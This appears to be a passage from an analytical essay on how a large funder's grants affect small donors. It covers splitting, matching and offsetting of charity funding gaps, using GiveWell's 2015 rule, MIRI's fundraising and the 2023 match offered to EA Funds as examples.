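The disclosed $1 million gift to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI) was harder to handle. SCI would have raised $6.3 million if GiveWell had fully accounted for the gift, and $7.3 million if GiveWell had never heard about it. GiveWell and the donor agreed on a target halfway between, $6.8 million. The gift therefore raised SCI's expected income by $500,000, a crowding-out rate of 50 cents per dollar.

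The compromise was based on what each side could have achieved by exploiting its information, not on what each side wanted. The donor would have liked SCI to receive as much as $8.3 million. David Barry, commenting on GiveWell's post, calculated that averaging the two preferred targets, weighted by the money behind each, would have given $6.77 million, almost the same as the actual compromise. But under that rule, a donor who claimed to want $25 million for SCI could have raised the target by $4.35 million with a gift of only $1 million. Barry preferred a weighted average of the two possible outcomes, which would have put the target at about $6.5 million.

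### Offsetting, matching and splitting

In 2015 the charities could use far more money, and Good Ventures could have given them anything from nothing to over $100 million. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three rules for a large donor. It can wait and fill whatever gap small donors leave, which offsets their gifts; match their gifts dollar for dollar; or split the gap, paying a fixed share regardless of what they give. The table applies each rule to a $10 million gap, with the large donor's share set at half for splitting.

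| Rule | Total if small donors give $2m | Total if small donors give $6m | What one more small dollar adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offsetting | $10m | $10m | Nothing |
| Matching | $4m | $12m | $2 |
| Splitting | $7m | $11m | $1 |

Offsetting always fills the gap, but it gives small donors no reason to contribute. GiveWell thought most of them would not notice this, but it did not want its advice to appeal only to people who misunderstood it. It also worried that if Good Ventures became known for filling every good gap it found, other donors would avoid the causes it was interested in.

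In theory, matching gives small donors the strongest incentive, but the experiments described earlier found that people respond weakly to the match rate. Its drawback is that the large donor gives least when the charities are shortest of money. The large donor also has to follow the small donors' choice of charity.

Splitting the gap is a compromise. The large donor fills a substantial part of it, and each dollar from a small donor adds exactly a dollar, but small donors may not fill the rest. Their incentive to give also depends on how the large donor chooses its share. If it sets that share by forecasting what others will give, it offsets their gifts in advance.

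The economist Nageeb Ali had not come across splitting before he spoke to GiveWell in May 2016, but he thought it defensible. Splitting coordinates people who cannot all talk to one another and, unlike matching, leaves the small donors a definite sum to raise. Ali compared it to a rule of thumb for people who share a goal but cannot communicate, in which each of *n* people does 1/*n* of the work. If everyone follows the rule, the job gets done exactly once.

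### The 2015 rule

GiveWell divided each charity's funding gap into parts and ranked them. It considered $24.9 million of these gaps so valuable to fill that it wanted Good Ventures to provide the full amount. Most of this money would help charities grow, for instance by letting the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, work in a fifth country. A smaller part ensured that every top charity received at least $1 million, to give other charities a reason to meet GiveWell's standards.

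GiveWell then added up all the gaps that were clearly a better use of money than giving cash to very poor people and that it would be happy to offer to individual donors. These came to $88.8 million, including the $24.9 million. It recommended that Good Ventures give 100 per cent of the must-fund gaps or 50 per cent of all the suitable ones, whichever was greater. This came to $44.4 million, half of the $88.8 million.

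GiveWell thought it reasonable for one committed major donor to fill 50 per cent of the funding gap and for everyone else to fill the rest. It chose a round number largely so that the share would not be, or seem to be, based on a forecast of individual giving. GiveWell still had to judge which gaps to count. It counted the eight highest-ranked gaps and half of the ninth, which add up to $88.8 million based on the list in GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015). Counting all of the ninth would have added $6 million to Good Ventures' grants.

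Good Ventures was to fill the charities' funding gaps in order of rank until the money ran out, so it did not pay half of each gap.

| Charity | Total gap | Recommended from Good Ventures | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | $98.2m | $22.8m | 23% |
| GiveDirectly | $84.0m | $9.8m | 12% |
| SCI | $26.3m | $1.0m | 4% |
| Deworm the World | $19.0m | $10.8m | 57% |

These totals include money that the charities would probably not need that year. On a stricter measure, the Against Malaria Foundation needed about $27.5 million to have a better-than-even chance that a lack of funds would not slow its work. GiveWell expected all other donors to give about $15 million by the end of January. Even if all of that had gone to the foundation, it would have been about $12.5 million short.

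### A second round of giving

Ali and GiveWell also discussed a scheme that combines splitting with offsetting. Good Ventures would first pay half of each charity's gap, wait to see what individuals gave, and then fill part of what remained. It could pay half of the remainder, or enough to bring the total from all donors to 80 per cent of the original gap.

These versions give small donors different incentives. In the earlier example of a $10 million gap, suppose the large donor gives $5 million in the first round. If it later pays half of whatever is left, the charity gets at least $7.5 million, and each dollar from small donors adds 50 cents to the total. If it instead guarantees 80 per cent of the gap, the charity gets at least $8 million, but the first $3 million from small donors adds nothing, because the large donor would have supplied that money anyway. Each dollar after that adds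 a full dollar. A small donor who expects the others to give less than $3 million therefore has little reason to give, and if they all expect this, they will all be right. Paying half of the remainder avoids this problem, though it can leave a slightly larger gap.

Under Ali's proposal, GiveWell could use its latest information about the charities to decide how much of the remainder to fill. It could publish the formula in advance so that donors can work out how much of their gift the large donor would offset.

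### Gaps that carry over

Splitting gives a small donor full credit for her gift only if the gap disappears at the end of the year, and often it doesn't. In *GiveWell*, a series of blog posts about the 2015 decision, Ben Hoffman reports Carl Shulman's point that the large donor will eventually offset part of the small donors' gifts if it splits the remaining gap again each year.

Suppose a small donor gives $100 to a charity whose unmet needs all carry over to the next year. Next year's gap is $100 smaller, so a large donor that always funds half the gap gives $50 less. That leaves the following year's gap $50 smaller, and the large donor gives $25 less. Its cuts offset 50 per cent of the original gift after one year, 75 per cent after two and 87.5 per cent after three.

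Splitting more often speeds this up. A large donor who pays half of the remaining gap every day in December would reduce a charity's $1 billion gap to 47 cents by the end of the month, even if nobody else gave anything, so it would be strange to describe this as paying half.

Annual splitting can also leave the large donor paying for nearly everything. If a charity has $100 million of new needs each year and nobody else gives, the large donor pays $50 million in the first year and $75 million in the second, and its grants approach $100 million a year. All the needs are then met, but about a year late.

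In practice some needs lapse before anyone pays for them, and a small gift that meets one of these has a lasting effect. Suppose a fraction *x* of the unfilled gap lapses each year. Of the need that a $100 gift meets, $100*x* would have lapsed by the next year. The large donor would have paid for half of the rest, and the other half would have gone unfilled for another year, when a fraction *x* of it would have lapsed, and so on. The needs that would never otherwise have been met add up to

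100*x* × [1 + (1 − *x*)/2 + ((1 − *x*)/2)² + …] = 100 × 2*x*/(1 + *x*).

| Unfilled need that lapses each year | Lasting effect of a $100 gift | Crowding-out rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $18 | 82 cents |
| 25% | $40 | 60 cents |
| 50% | $67 | 33 cents |

The offset rate also rises with the share of the gap that the large donor pays. If a quarter of unfilled need lapses each year, a large donor who pays 80 per cent of the gap eventually offsets 71 cents of each dollar small donors give, compared with 60 cents for one who pays half.

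A small gift can also lead the large donor to give more later, because a young charity that receives more this year may hire people, take on more work and have a larger gap next year. GiveWell noted in 2014 that a gift might reduce Good Ventures' grant the following year, but it considered the link weak because circumstances changed so much from year to year and it usually recommended grants in round numbers.

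A large donor could avoid most of the problem by paying half of each year's new needs and leaving old ones to others. This would give it less control over total funding, and an important need that small donors missed in the first year might never be met. The large donor could also estimate how much of other donors' giving it will offset and tell them, which would at least be honest.

### Should Good Ventures have filled the whole gap?

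Good Ventures could easily have afforded the other $44.4 million. In 2015 GiveWell's tentative best guess was that its top charities were a better use of money than whatever Good Ventures would eventually fund with its last dollar. Hoffman, who had worked with GiveWell, argued that Good Ventures should have filled the whole gap if this guess was right and given the top charities nothing if it was wrong.

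Hoffman was not worried about crowding out. He argued that donors who find their favourite charity fully funded usually move on to their second choice rather than stop giving. Since they had picked the same favourite as Good Ventures, their second choice was probably good too.

A commenter on Hoffman's post disagreed, arguing that GiveWell was much better at assessing charities than most of its donors, so the charities they chose instead could be much worse. The commenter thought some donors would stop giving, because they had been glad to support an excellent charity but did not want to spend hours looking for another. These donors would also stop paying attention to GiveWell, and might not return when Good Ventures' money ran out.

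Whether full funding would have done more good depends on how useful the money would have been elsewhere. If Good Ventures had paid the other $44.4 million, and the other donors had therefore given their expected $15 million to their second choices, the top charities would have gained $29.4 million. If Good Ventures' last dollar does 90 per cent as much good as a dollar at a top charity, it would have given up the equivalent of $40 million at the top charities. Full funding would then have been worthwhile only if the other donors' second choices were at least 70 per cent as good as the top charities. If Good Ventures' last dollar does only half as much good, full funding would have been worthwhile even if the other donors' $15 million had done no good at all.

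Open Philanthropy, which advised Good Ventures, thought its situation was closer to the 90 per cent case. It guessed that its last dollar would do only slightly less good than a dollar given to the top charities, and that the displaced donations would lose more of their value. GiveWell also expected individual giving to grow substantially, so the amount at risk in later years could have been much more than $15 million.

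Hoffman also objected to the attitude behind splitting, which he compared to betraying a partner who has so far cooperated. He suggested that Good Ventures commit to filling the gap, then watch whether other donors kept giving. A commenter on Hoffman's *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* replied that if other donors did, the charities would end up with more than they could use. Hoffman answered that Good Ventures could hold back what it expected from others and fill any remaining gap later, even after the giving season. But this is offsetting, and it has the incentive problem that GiveWell had been trying to avoid. It works well only if Hoffman is right that the displaced money would be well spent.

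Hoffman also objected to what partial funding implied to the public. When a rich foundation supports a charity but leaves it short of money, people may conclude that the foundation considers the charity one of the best uses of its money and cannot afford to give more. He doubted that both could be true and called the result "funding gap theater", though he did not think anyone had meant to deceive. Donors who read GiveWell's published reasons for holding back would not have been misled, but many probably did not read them.

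### Was half a fair share?

Hoffman thought that if Good Ventures paid only its fair share, that share should be much more than half. The third part of *GiveWell* assumed that the foundation would spend about $10 billion over 20 years, or $500 million a year. GiveWell's other donors gave about $40 million in 2015. Splitting the gap in proportion to these sums would make Good Ventures' share 93%. Since 2015 was an unusually good year for GiveWell's publicity, Hoffman put the figure at "well in excess of 80%".

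Basing a large donor's share of the gap on what other donors currently give rewards them for giving less, which is why GiveWell avoided doing so. But the reward is small when one donor gives so much more than the others. If the other donors had cut their giving by $20 million, Hoffman's formula would have raised Good Ventures' share of the $88.8 million gap from 93 to 96 per cent, or by about $3 million.

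The bigger problem is that a 93 per cent share would have left only about $6.6 million of suitable gaps for donors who were expected to give $15 million. GiveWell would have had to send the rest to charities or programmes it ranked lower. Its case for 50 per cent depended on what individuals might give in the long run if they still had something good to fund.

Cotton-Barratt and Leather tried to derive a fair split from bargaining theory, in a preliminary note from 2016. They consider two donors who share a favourite charity but have different second choices. Each donor first pays for any part of the gap that the other cannot afford. They then divide the rest according to how strongly each prefers the favourite. Let *t* be the value a donor places on a dollar for the favourite, on a scale where a dollar for her own second choice is worth 1 and a dollar for the other donor's second choice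 is worth 0. Donor A's share of the rest is

(1 + *t*<sub>A</sub> − *t*<sub>B</sub>)/2,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. If *t* is 1.5 for A and 1.2 for B, A pays 65 per cent. If they feel equally strongly, each pays half.

This formula can support either side of the dispute. It gives a share close to Hoffman's figure if we treat the individual donors as one person who can afford $15 million and cares as much about the top charities as Good Ventures does. Good Ventures then pays the $73.8 million that this person cannot afford plus half of the remaining $15 million, which is 92 per cent of the gap. If the individuals could together afford the entire gap, each side would pay half, as GiveWell proposed. The fair share therefore depends on whether we count what small donors are giving or what they could give.

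The formula also has a practical weakness, because each donor can reduce her share by understating how much she likes the favourite, as Alice and Bob could. GiveWell's flat 50 per cent doesn't adjust for how much each donor cares, but nobody can lower her share by misstating her preferences.

### Small donors as scouts

Full funding might also free small donors to look for projects that the large donor has missed. A well-known charity with a permanent funding gap absorbs money that could otherwise help new groups get started. If the large donor filled that gap, small donors with the time and knowledge could support riskier projects, and the large donor could later take over funding the ones that succeeded. Donors who did not want to search could give to a fund run by the large donor's staff.

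The reader who defended GiveWell's policy said he did something similar in AI safety. He thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, was worth funding, and perhaps better than the smaller projects he knew of. But many people could see its merits, including software engineers with no time to investigate lesser-known work. His job let him talk at length with people starting small projects, so he left funding the institute to others and saved his money for the small projects.

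How well this works depends on who the small donors are. Many people follow GiveWell because they don't want to do their own research, so they are unlikely to become good at finding charities themselves if it runs out of ones to recommend. A small alignment donor who works in the field may know things that a foundation's staff do not. She could benefit from having her favourite project fully funded, because she could then use that knowledge to find others.

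Full funding can also discourage people from looking for promising projects, if they assume that the large donor will look at everything. Hoffman knew of several people who had been reluctant to investigate a project because they did not want to intrude on Open Philanthropy's work. He thought this crowding out of attention was a bigger problem than the crowding out of money. He proposed that Open Philanthropy publish what it was investigating, what it had abandoned and why, so that small donors could see what nobody was investigating.

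A charity with one funder is also at greater risk if that funder decides to stop giving. Open Philanthropy planned to reduce this risk with exit grants, which phase out support to give the charity time to adjust.

### Why the rule lasted only a year

Good Ventures dropped the 50 per cent rule in 2016 because its advisers had come to see more value in saving money. They now thought the foundation's last dollar would probably do more good than a gift to the top charities (Karnofsky, 2016, *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*).

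Karnofsky illustrated this with four possibilities, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of providing a use for the money five times as good as the top charities. One was that reducing the risks of advanced AI, or of pandemics, would turn out to need billions of dollars. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. A 34 per cent chance of doing five times as much good is worth 1.7 times as much as a certain gift to the top charities, even if the money otherwise achieves nothing. He stressed that the guess might soon change again.

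By itself, this was a reason to give the top charities as little as possible. But Karnofsky recommended $50 million, slightly more than the previous year's $44.4 million. He did not want to disrupt the plans of charities and other donors each time his view changed, and he was uncomfortable putting everything into unconventional causes when he was so unsure of the arguments for them.

Good Ventures has since set its budget for the top charities based on its total giving and priorities, not the size of their funding gaps. GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2016* (2016) took Good Ventures' $50 million as given and ranked the gaps that remained for other donors. GiveWell (2017) planned to put more effort into finding such donors.

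A fixed budget gives small donors much the same incentive as splitting, because their gifts do not change how much the large donor gives in total. It also avoids the carry-over problem, since a smaller gap next year does not mean a smaller budget. The large donor can still move its money between charities in response to what others give, and it does not promise to fill any particular part of the gap.

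Splitting remained Open Philanthropy's default for the hardest coordination problems. But Karnofsky regretted spending so much of 2016 on coordination and so little on estimating the value of the last dollar. The $44.4 million example supports his view. Raising the value of Good Ventures' last dollar from 90 to 100 per cent of a top charity's makes full funding worse by $4.4 million, while an equal change in the value of other donors' second choices makes a difference of only $1.5 million.

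## Has the largest alignment funder pushed other donors out or drawn them in?

Nobody appears to have measured how other alignment donors respond to Good Ventures. The evidence consists of a few donors' explanations of their gifts, one research group's fundraising totals, Coefficient Giving's own statements, and a match offered to two grantmaking funds in 2023. It suggests that Good Ventures has changed where some donors give, but does not show whether they give more or less to alignment in total.

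### Paying about half of a budget

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, wrote that it typically avoided supplying more than half of an organisation's money, because an organisation that relied on it too heavily would have a fragile income. *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a grant limited in this way. MIRI received $1.25 million a year for three years, half of a conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend. The grant was conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy was willing to consider giving more, but only if MIRI raised enough from others to keep Open Philanthropy's share to half.

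Unlike splitting, this policy made the large donor's money depend on other people's.

The limit was never strict. Open Philanthropy has supplied more than half the income of many organisations, and sometimes about 95 per cent. It has also calculated a "fair share" based on its share of the money available for a given kind of work, which was often about two-thirds.

Coefficient Giving reported that by October 2025 many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their funding to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. It said this can create an implicit match, in which a dollar from another donor brings in about a dollar from Good Ventures. It had also occasionally offered formal one-for-one matches.

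An implicit match works only up to a point. Suppose a research group can use $2 million, Good Ventures is willing to provide all of it, and the group accepts no more than half its income from any one funder.

| Other donors give | Good Ventures gives | Group's income | What another outside dollar adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6m | $0.6m | $1.2m | $2 |
| $0.9m | $0.9m | $1.8m | $2 |
| $1.4m | $0.6m | $2.0m | Nothing |

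Good Ventures gives the group a dollar for each dollar from other donors, until their gifts total $1 million. After that the group has all the money it can use, and Good Ventures can withdraw a dollar for each further dollar other donors give. A small donor who doesn't know whether the others have already given $1 million cannot tell whether Good Ventures will match her gift or reduce its own by the same amount.

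The size of the match depends on how much of its income a group will accept from one funder. If the limit is two-thirds, each outside dollar lets the group take another $2 from Good Ventures, compared with 67 cents if the limit is 40 per cent. If Good Ventures has already decided, for other reasons, to give less than the limit allows, an outside dollar doesn't increase its grant.

All this concerns how Good Ventures responds to other donors. For Good Ventures to draw in other donors, the implicit match would also have to lead them to give more, and Coefficient Giving offered no figures on that.

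### MIRI's falling donations

MIRI's fundraising looks at first like a case of crowding out. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reports that MIRI's year-end campaign raised $2.5 million in 2017, $947,000 in 2018 and $601,000 in 2019. Open Philanthropy's support grew over the same period. In February 2019 it added a two-year grant of $2,652,500 to the one it had made in 2017.

If an earlier grant of $500,000, from 2016, paid for 2017 and the later grants were spread evenly over their terms, Open Philanthropy's support rose by $750,000 in 2018, while the fundraiser brought in about $1.55 million less. Taken at face value, each extra dollar of support crowded out more than $2 in donations. On the same assumptions, support rose by another $1.3 million in 2019 and the fundraiser fell by about $350,000, a rate of 26 cents per dollar. Rates this far apart suggest that something other than Open Philanthropy's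 support caused most of the fall in donations.

MIRI listed eight possible causes and did not know how much each one mattered. Cryptocurrency prices had been much higher in 2017, and some donors were waiting for them to recover. MIRI had started keeping most of its research private, so donors had less to judge it by. One to four large donors strongly affected the total each year, and in 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000.

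MIRI's list did not include Open Philanthropy's grants, but it did include the possibility that some donors might see less need for their money now that MIRI's budget had grown so much. Open Philanthropy had paid for part of that growth. In 2016, the year of the first grant, MIRI had also mentioned that a few regular donors were giving less than usual, but this may have been unrelated to the grant.

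The same figures are also consistent with crowding in. The 2017 fundraiser, by far the most successful of the three, opened about three weeks after MIRI announced a large grant that depended on its raising money from others. High cryptocurrency prices explain the fundraiser's success at least as well.

### Donors who went elsewhere

Donors' own accounts are better evidence of motive. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (2016), a first-time donor explained that research connecting AI safety with mainstream AI was growing quickly and was short of talented people rather than money. MIRI, by contrast, had recently missed its funding target. The donor did not fully endorse MIRI's approach, but guessed that this difference in need made money 5 to 20 times more useful there, relative to labour, than in other technical safety work. A commenter who worked at Open Philanthropy and had once been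 a MIRI executive gave to MIRI that year for similar reasons.

This donor was responding to an influx of money from several sources, so the case is not specifically about Open Philanthropy. The donor still gave to alignment, but considered whether the best use of money after the influx was outside AI safety. If others had acted on that thought, alignment would have lost their gifts.

*Where I Am Donating in 2024* gives a different motive. Its author avoided anything that Open Philanthropy had funded, being 80 per cent confident that Open Philanthropy had bad judgement on AI policy, and said explicitly that the reason was not that such groups had enough money. A commenter found it bizarre to treat a grant as such strong evidence against the recipient.

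If a grant from Open Philanthropy deters a donor who distrusts its judgement, that is a kind of crowding out that the standard model omits. The grant has the opposite effect of a lead gift, because the large donor's approval makes the project look worse to the other donor. The group then loses money it still needs. But such a donor may dislike the groups Open Philanthropy chooses anyway, in which case the grant doesn't affect their decision.

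Advice to individual donors has also changed with the large funders' budgets. Around 2018, established AI safety organisations seemed to have nearly all the money they could use, so advisers encouraged individuals to look for very new organisations and judge them largely on their people. By late 2024, advisers were pointing donors towards groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding or was badly placed to fund. These included political campaigns, which foundations cannot contribute to, and think tanks outside the United States that did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Individuals could also provide early funding for small or urgent projects that Open Philanthropy's staff had no time to assess, then refer the successful ones to Open Philanthropy.

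The advice in both years was to give where the largest funder, Good Ventures, was not giving. Donors who followed it moved away from some groups because of Good Ventures but stayed in the field. Among these donors, the crowding-out rate could be high for an established organisation and close to zero for alignment as a whole.

Other people may have concluded that their money wasn't needed. In the early 2020s, some small charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, found it harder to raise money because potential donors assumed that everything worthwhile was already funded. That complaint was about the movement in general, so it is only weak evidence about alignment, but it does suggest that a large funder can discourage gifts to groups it has never supported.

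### Recruiting other donors

Coefficient Giving wants more donors in the field. In October 2025 it said it could typically point outside funders to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants that Good Ventures still makes. Its partnerships team was then advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. It invited anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to get in touch.

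Coefficient Giving says that Good Ventures cannot or will not make some grants that are much better than its marginal one. Good Ventures chooses not to support certain kinds of work, some policy groups need money from a funder with a different political or national identity, and some grantees have reached their limit on the share of their funding that comes from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving also conceded that it had blind spots and had been slow to expand its technical safety grants. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making some technical safety grants in the meantime.

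These reasons make a multiple above 1 plausible, but Coefficient Giving published no calculation behind the range of 2 to 5, and it had an interest in persuading donors. The range also applies only to grants it would recommend to a donor who asks.

Recruiting other donors seems to be working, at least for Coefficient Giving. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) put the share of money from funders other than Good Ventures at about 15 per cent in 2024. According to Coefficient Giving, these funders provided over $200 million of a total of over $1 billion in 2025, or roughly a fifth. Both figures cover all its causes, including global health.

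It is unclear how much of this money is new. Some of these donors would have given to the same causes without advice, and others may have moved money from grants they would have chosen themselves. Even a donor who would otherwise have given nothing may have given because of a conversation with an adviser rather than a grant from Good Ventures, in which case the donation would not count as crowding in by the foundation.

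Offsetting is also easier when several donors share one adviser. Berger acknowledged this risk and wrote that his organisation did not yet have clear principles for dealing with it, beyond being open with donors about the risks and safeguards in each case.

Some alignment groups now have several large funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a technical research organisation, obtained commitments of over $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. The announcement does not indicate whether any of them gave because another had, and they may all have reached the same view of FAR.AI's work independently.

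### The 2023 match

The closest thing to a test began in August 2023, when Open Philanthropy changed how it supported two grantmaking funds. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, mainly for work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology. The EA Infrastructure Fund supports the effective altruism community, so only part of its work bears on alignment. In 2022 Open Philanthropy provided 40 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money and 84 per cent of the EA Infrastructure Fund's.

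Open Philanthropy had supported the funds through fixed grants. Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh (2023), who worked on the funds, explained that an extra dollar from the public could therefore lead Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less and spend it on its other projects. Open Philanthropy replaced the fixed grants with a six-month match, under which it would add $2 for every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5 million for each fund.

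According to EA Funds, which runs both funds, the match generally excluded anyone who gave the two funds a combined total of more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to related causes. Open Philanthropy did not want the funds to become more dependent on the existing major donors. It also warned that the match was not necessarily a strong endorsement, since its purpose was to increase the influence of people who had judged the funds for themselves. Many lead gifts attract other donors by signalling quality, but Open Philanthropy played down that signal.

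| Date | Match used, Long-Term Future Fund | Match used, EA Infrastructure Fund |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2023 | $2.2m | $1.0m |
| 21 December 2023 | $3.5m (full) | $1.3m |
| 2 January 2024 | $3.5m | about $1.5m |
| Final | $3.5m | about $2.0m |

The September figures include firm promises. On 21 December the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) announced that its match was full, which required $1.75 million from other donors. In *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024*, the EA Infrastructure Fund reports raising about $1.2 million from individuals, of which about $1 million qualified for the match. Open Philanthropy added $2 million, bringing the fund's total to $3.2 million and leaving about $1.5 million of the match unclaimed.

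Donations to the Infrastructure Fund came mostly at the start and the end. Donors gave or promised about $500,000 in the first six weeks, about $150,000 over the next 14 weeks, and about $350,000 in the six weeks before the deadline. In January, the EA Infrastructure Fund (2024) told people that roughly $2 million of matching money would probably go unused without their help.

Before the match started, EA Funds forecast that donors would give about $720,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund and $402,000 to the Infrastructure Fund over the six months. Both funds raised far more. If the forecasts were right about what people would have given without a match, each matching dollar drew in about 30 cents of extra donations at both funds. In Karlan and List's experiment on an American civil liberties group, a match at the same rate drew in 10 cents.

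The forecasts are a poor baseline, however. EA Funds extrapolated them from the previous few months' donations, which falls in cryptocurrency and technology shares had probably reduced. It also did not adjust for December, when people give more. Some regular donors had probably brought their gifts forward, as Zhang and Parikh noted in September, so part of the increase may be money that they would otherwise have given later.

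A deeper problem is that the donation totals can't separate the effects of two changes Open Philanthropy made at once. It offered a match and stopped providing a guaranteed amount, and the funds appealed urgently for help. Donors who gave because of the match were drawn in by Open Philanthropy's money, but if others gave because the guaranteed money had gone, that would suggest the old grants had been crowding them out.

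Donors expressed both motives in comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's Manifund page. One called the match an additional reason to give, and another planned to keep donating while it lasted. The AI researcher Evan Hubinger instead cited the fund's unusual need for money. He committed what remained of the grant budget Manifund had given him, except for a reserve in case an outstanding project came along. At least some of the fund's gain therefore came from money already set aside for similar work.

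Comparing the two funds does not help much in judging the match's effect, because both had the same match. The Infrastructure Fund raised less, but it started with fewer outside donors and was changing its strategy at the time. The match also excluded very large donors, so it is weak evidence of how Good Ventures affects other foundations.

Extra donations also did not always pay for more work. The Long-Term Future Fund was so short of money in September that it was turning down projects it would normally have supported, and Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the extra donations let it lower its standard for funding projects again. The Infrastructure Fund granted only about $1.4 million in the nine and a half months to the end of March 2024, and still had $2.3 million in reserve when it published its results. By November it held $3.3 million, and more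 money would not have changed its immediate decisions, according to *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* (EA Infrastructure Fund, 2024).

The field as a whole gained much less than the funds received. Open Philanthropy expected that it would otherwise have spent the matching money on other grantmaking projects in its programme on the long-term future, which includes AI safety. Of the $5.25 million that the match brought to the Long-Term Future Fund, $3.5 million was therefore mostly money moved from other projects in that programme. The other $1.75 million was new to the field only to the extent that donors would not otherwise have given it to similar work.

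### What a small gift is worth

The value of a small gift depends on how the large funder responds to it. Suppose a donor gives a dollar to a project, and Good Ventures then withdraws a share *d* of that dollar and spends it on its next-best grant. The project gains 1 − *d* and the next-best grant gains *d*. If the donor values a dollar at the project at *v* and a dollar at the next-best grant at *m*, her gift is worth

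(1 − *d*)*v* + *dm*.

Suppose *v* is 3 and *m* is 1, so she considers a dollar to the project three times as good as a dollar to the next-best grant. If Good Ventures does not respond, *d* is 0 and her dollar is worth 3. If it offsets her gift completely, *d* is 1 and her dollar is worth only 1, because in effect she has paid for the next-best grant. If it matches her dollar for dollar, *d* is −1. The project gains $2, worth 6, and the next-best grant loses $1, worth 1, so her dollar is worth 5.

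The table gives the value of her dollar for three opinions of the project, with *m* always 1.

| Good Ventures' response to her dollar | Project worth 3 | Project worth 1.5 | Project worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives $1 less | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No change | 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Gives $1 more | 5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Gives $2 more | 7 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The formula is equivalent to *v* − *d*(*v* − *m*), so Good Ventures' response matters only to the extent that the donor thinks one use of the money is better than the other. If she thinks they are equally good, it makes no difference to her whether Good Ventures matches her gift, offsets it or ignores it. If she thinks the next-best grant is better, as in the last column, a generous match makes her gift worth less, because it takes money from something she prefers.

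During the 2023 match, Zhang told donors in *Long-Term Future Fund* that he was reasonably confident the match was real, meaning that Open Philanthropy would not give the fund the money unless the public gave first. But he warned that the match could be worth much less than the threefold increase it seemed to offer, because the money came from Open Philanthropy's budget for similar work.

The formula also helps interpret Coefficient Giving's claim that outside donors can do 2 to 5 times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal grants. One reason it gave was that outside money can unlock money from Good Ventures. With a one-for-one match, a gift is worth 2 to 5 times a marginal grant if the project itself is worth 1.5 to 3 times as much. The 2 to 5 range may already include the match, so a donor who accepts the claim and then multiplies by the match could count it twice.

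A donor has to guess *d*. If she thinks that full offsetting and no response are equally likely, she can use the average, 0.5, and a gift to a project worth 3 is then worth 2. She should also count later responses. Suppose Good Ventures matches her dollar this year but gives 50 cents less next year because the project needs less. Good Ventures has then added 50 cents over the two years, and her dollar is worth 4, rather than the 5 she would get by counting only this year's match.

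### Who gets the credit?

When one donor's gift depends on another's, the two can together claim credit for more than they achieved. Suppose a new research group needs $300,000 to open. An engineer offers $100,000, a foundation offers $200,000, and neither can cover the other's share. Both can truthfully say that the group would not exist without their money, but if each claims the whole group as an achievement, they count it twice.

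Some writers in effective altruism have proposed dividing the credit by Shapley value, a method published by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in 1953. Each donor's share is the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the donors could join. Here the group needs both donations to exist, so only the second donor to join adds anything. The engineer and the foundation each come second in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit, although the foundation pays twice as much. If three foundations could each have supplied the $200,000, the engineer would get three-quarters of the credit, because she is harder to replace.

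Shapley values always add up to the total, so they are useful for comparing funders' records. They can also help funders avoid a bad joint decision. Suppose the research group is worth 100, and the engineer and the foundation each have another project worth 60. If each counts the full 100 because the group would fail without them, both choose the group and together they achieve 100. If each instead compared their Shapley credit of 50 with the 60 from their other project, they would choose the other projects and achieve 120.

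But the method can mislead a donor when the others have already decided. If the foundation has irrevocably paid its $200,000, the engineer adds 100 by completing the group and 60 by giving elsewhere, whatever her share of the credit. The earlier formula is the better guide for a small donor weighing a large funder's likely response.

### What data would settle the question?

To estimate crowding out by Good Ventures, a researcher would need dated records of other donors' gifts to all alignment groups, not just those that Good Ventures supports, and records of their gifts to other causes. Without both, the researcher could not tell whether a donor had moved her money or stopped giving.

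Public records are far too incomplete to show whether the largest alignment funder has pushed other donors out or drawn them in. Berger wrote in 2025 that Open Philanthropy's grants database generally left out money that it advised other donors on, so the database omits many of the gifts that would most easily show donors being drawn in. Records of Good Ventures' own grants can be ambiguous too. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2023) lists $5,026,513 for the two matched funds' grants and operating costs, but does not separate the match from other support.

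Better records would still not show what donors would have given otherwise. Coefficient Giving could learn more by offering a match to a random half of a group of similar grantees and an outright grant of the same expected size to the rest. Unlike the 2023 match, this would separate the effect of matching from the effect of cutting support. It would have to follow donors for several years to tell whether they had changed how much they gave or only when they gave it. Even then, a few large gifts could dominate the result, as they did in MIRI's fundraisers.

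Coefficient Giving could also ask the donors it advises to write down their plans before they see its recommendations or hear what Good Ventures will fund. Comparing those plans with their later gifts would give a rough idea of who gave more than planned, who gave less and who switched to another project. People do not always follow their plans, but this comparison would be better than asking donors a year later what they would have done.

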